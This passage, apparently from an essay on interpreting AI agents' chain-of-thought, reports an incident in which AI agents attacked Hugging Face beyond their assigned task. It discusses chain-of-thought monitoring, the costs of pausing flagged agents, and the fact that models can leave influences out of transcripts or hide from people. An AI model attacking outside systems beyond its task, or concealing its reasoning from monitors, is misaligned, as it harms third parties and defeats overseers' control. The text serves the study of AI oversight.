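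The objection therefore holds against anyone who stops after the first step. Most discursive readings of a single chain-of-thought stop there, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

### Does suspicion throw away useful warnings?

If an agent writes that it is about to attack another company, whoever is monitoring it should stop it without waiting for an experiment on recipient design. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards the company uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI estimates that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, though OpenAI made it in hindsight and has an interest in saying so.

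Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is more doubtful about monitoring. It quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong or "missing key details", and infers that a monitor built on the same kind of model may be a weak defence. The inference is only partly fair, because working out why hundreds of agents did something is much harder than noticing that one of them has written about doing it.

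Acting on a warning also requires less evidence than explaining it. Suppose a monitor flags 100 agents and only five are attacking something. Pausing an agent takes an hour, and cleaning up after an attack takes 1,000. Pausing all 100 uses 100 hours and saves 5,000, so it is worth doing. But saying that a particular flagged agent was attacking something would be wrong 95 times out of 100. The fourth step of the procedure applies to claims like that about a particular agent, and to decisions that rest on them, such as how to retrain the model. A confused model and a scheming one may write similar things but need different remedies.

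The procedure calls for much more caution when a transcript doesn't mention something. Hint tests show that models often leave out what influenced them, so a transcript with nothing alarming in it is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but notes that its searches could have missed stronger cases, especially if there were only a few.
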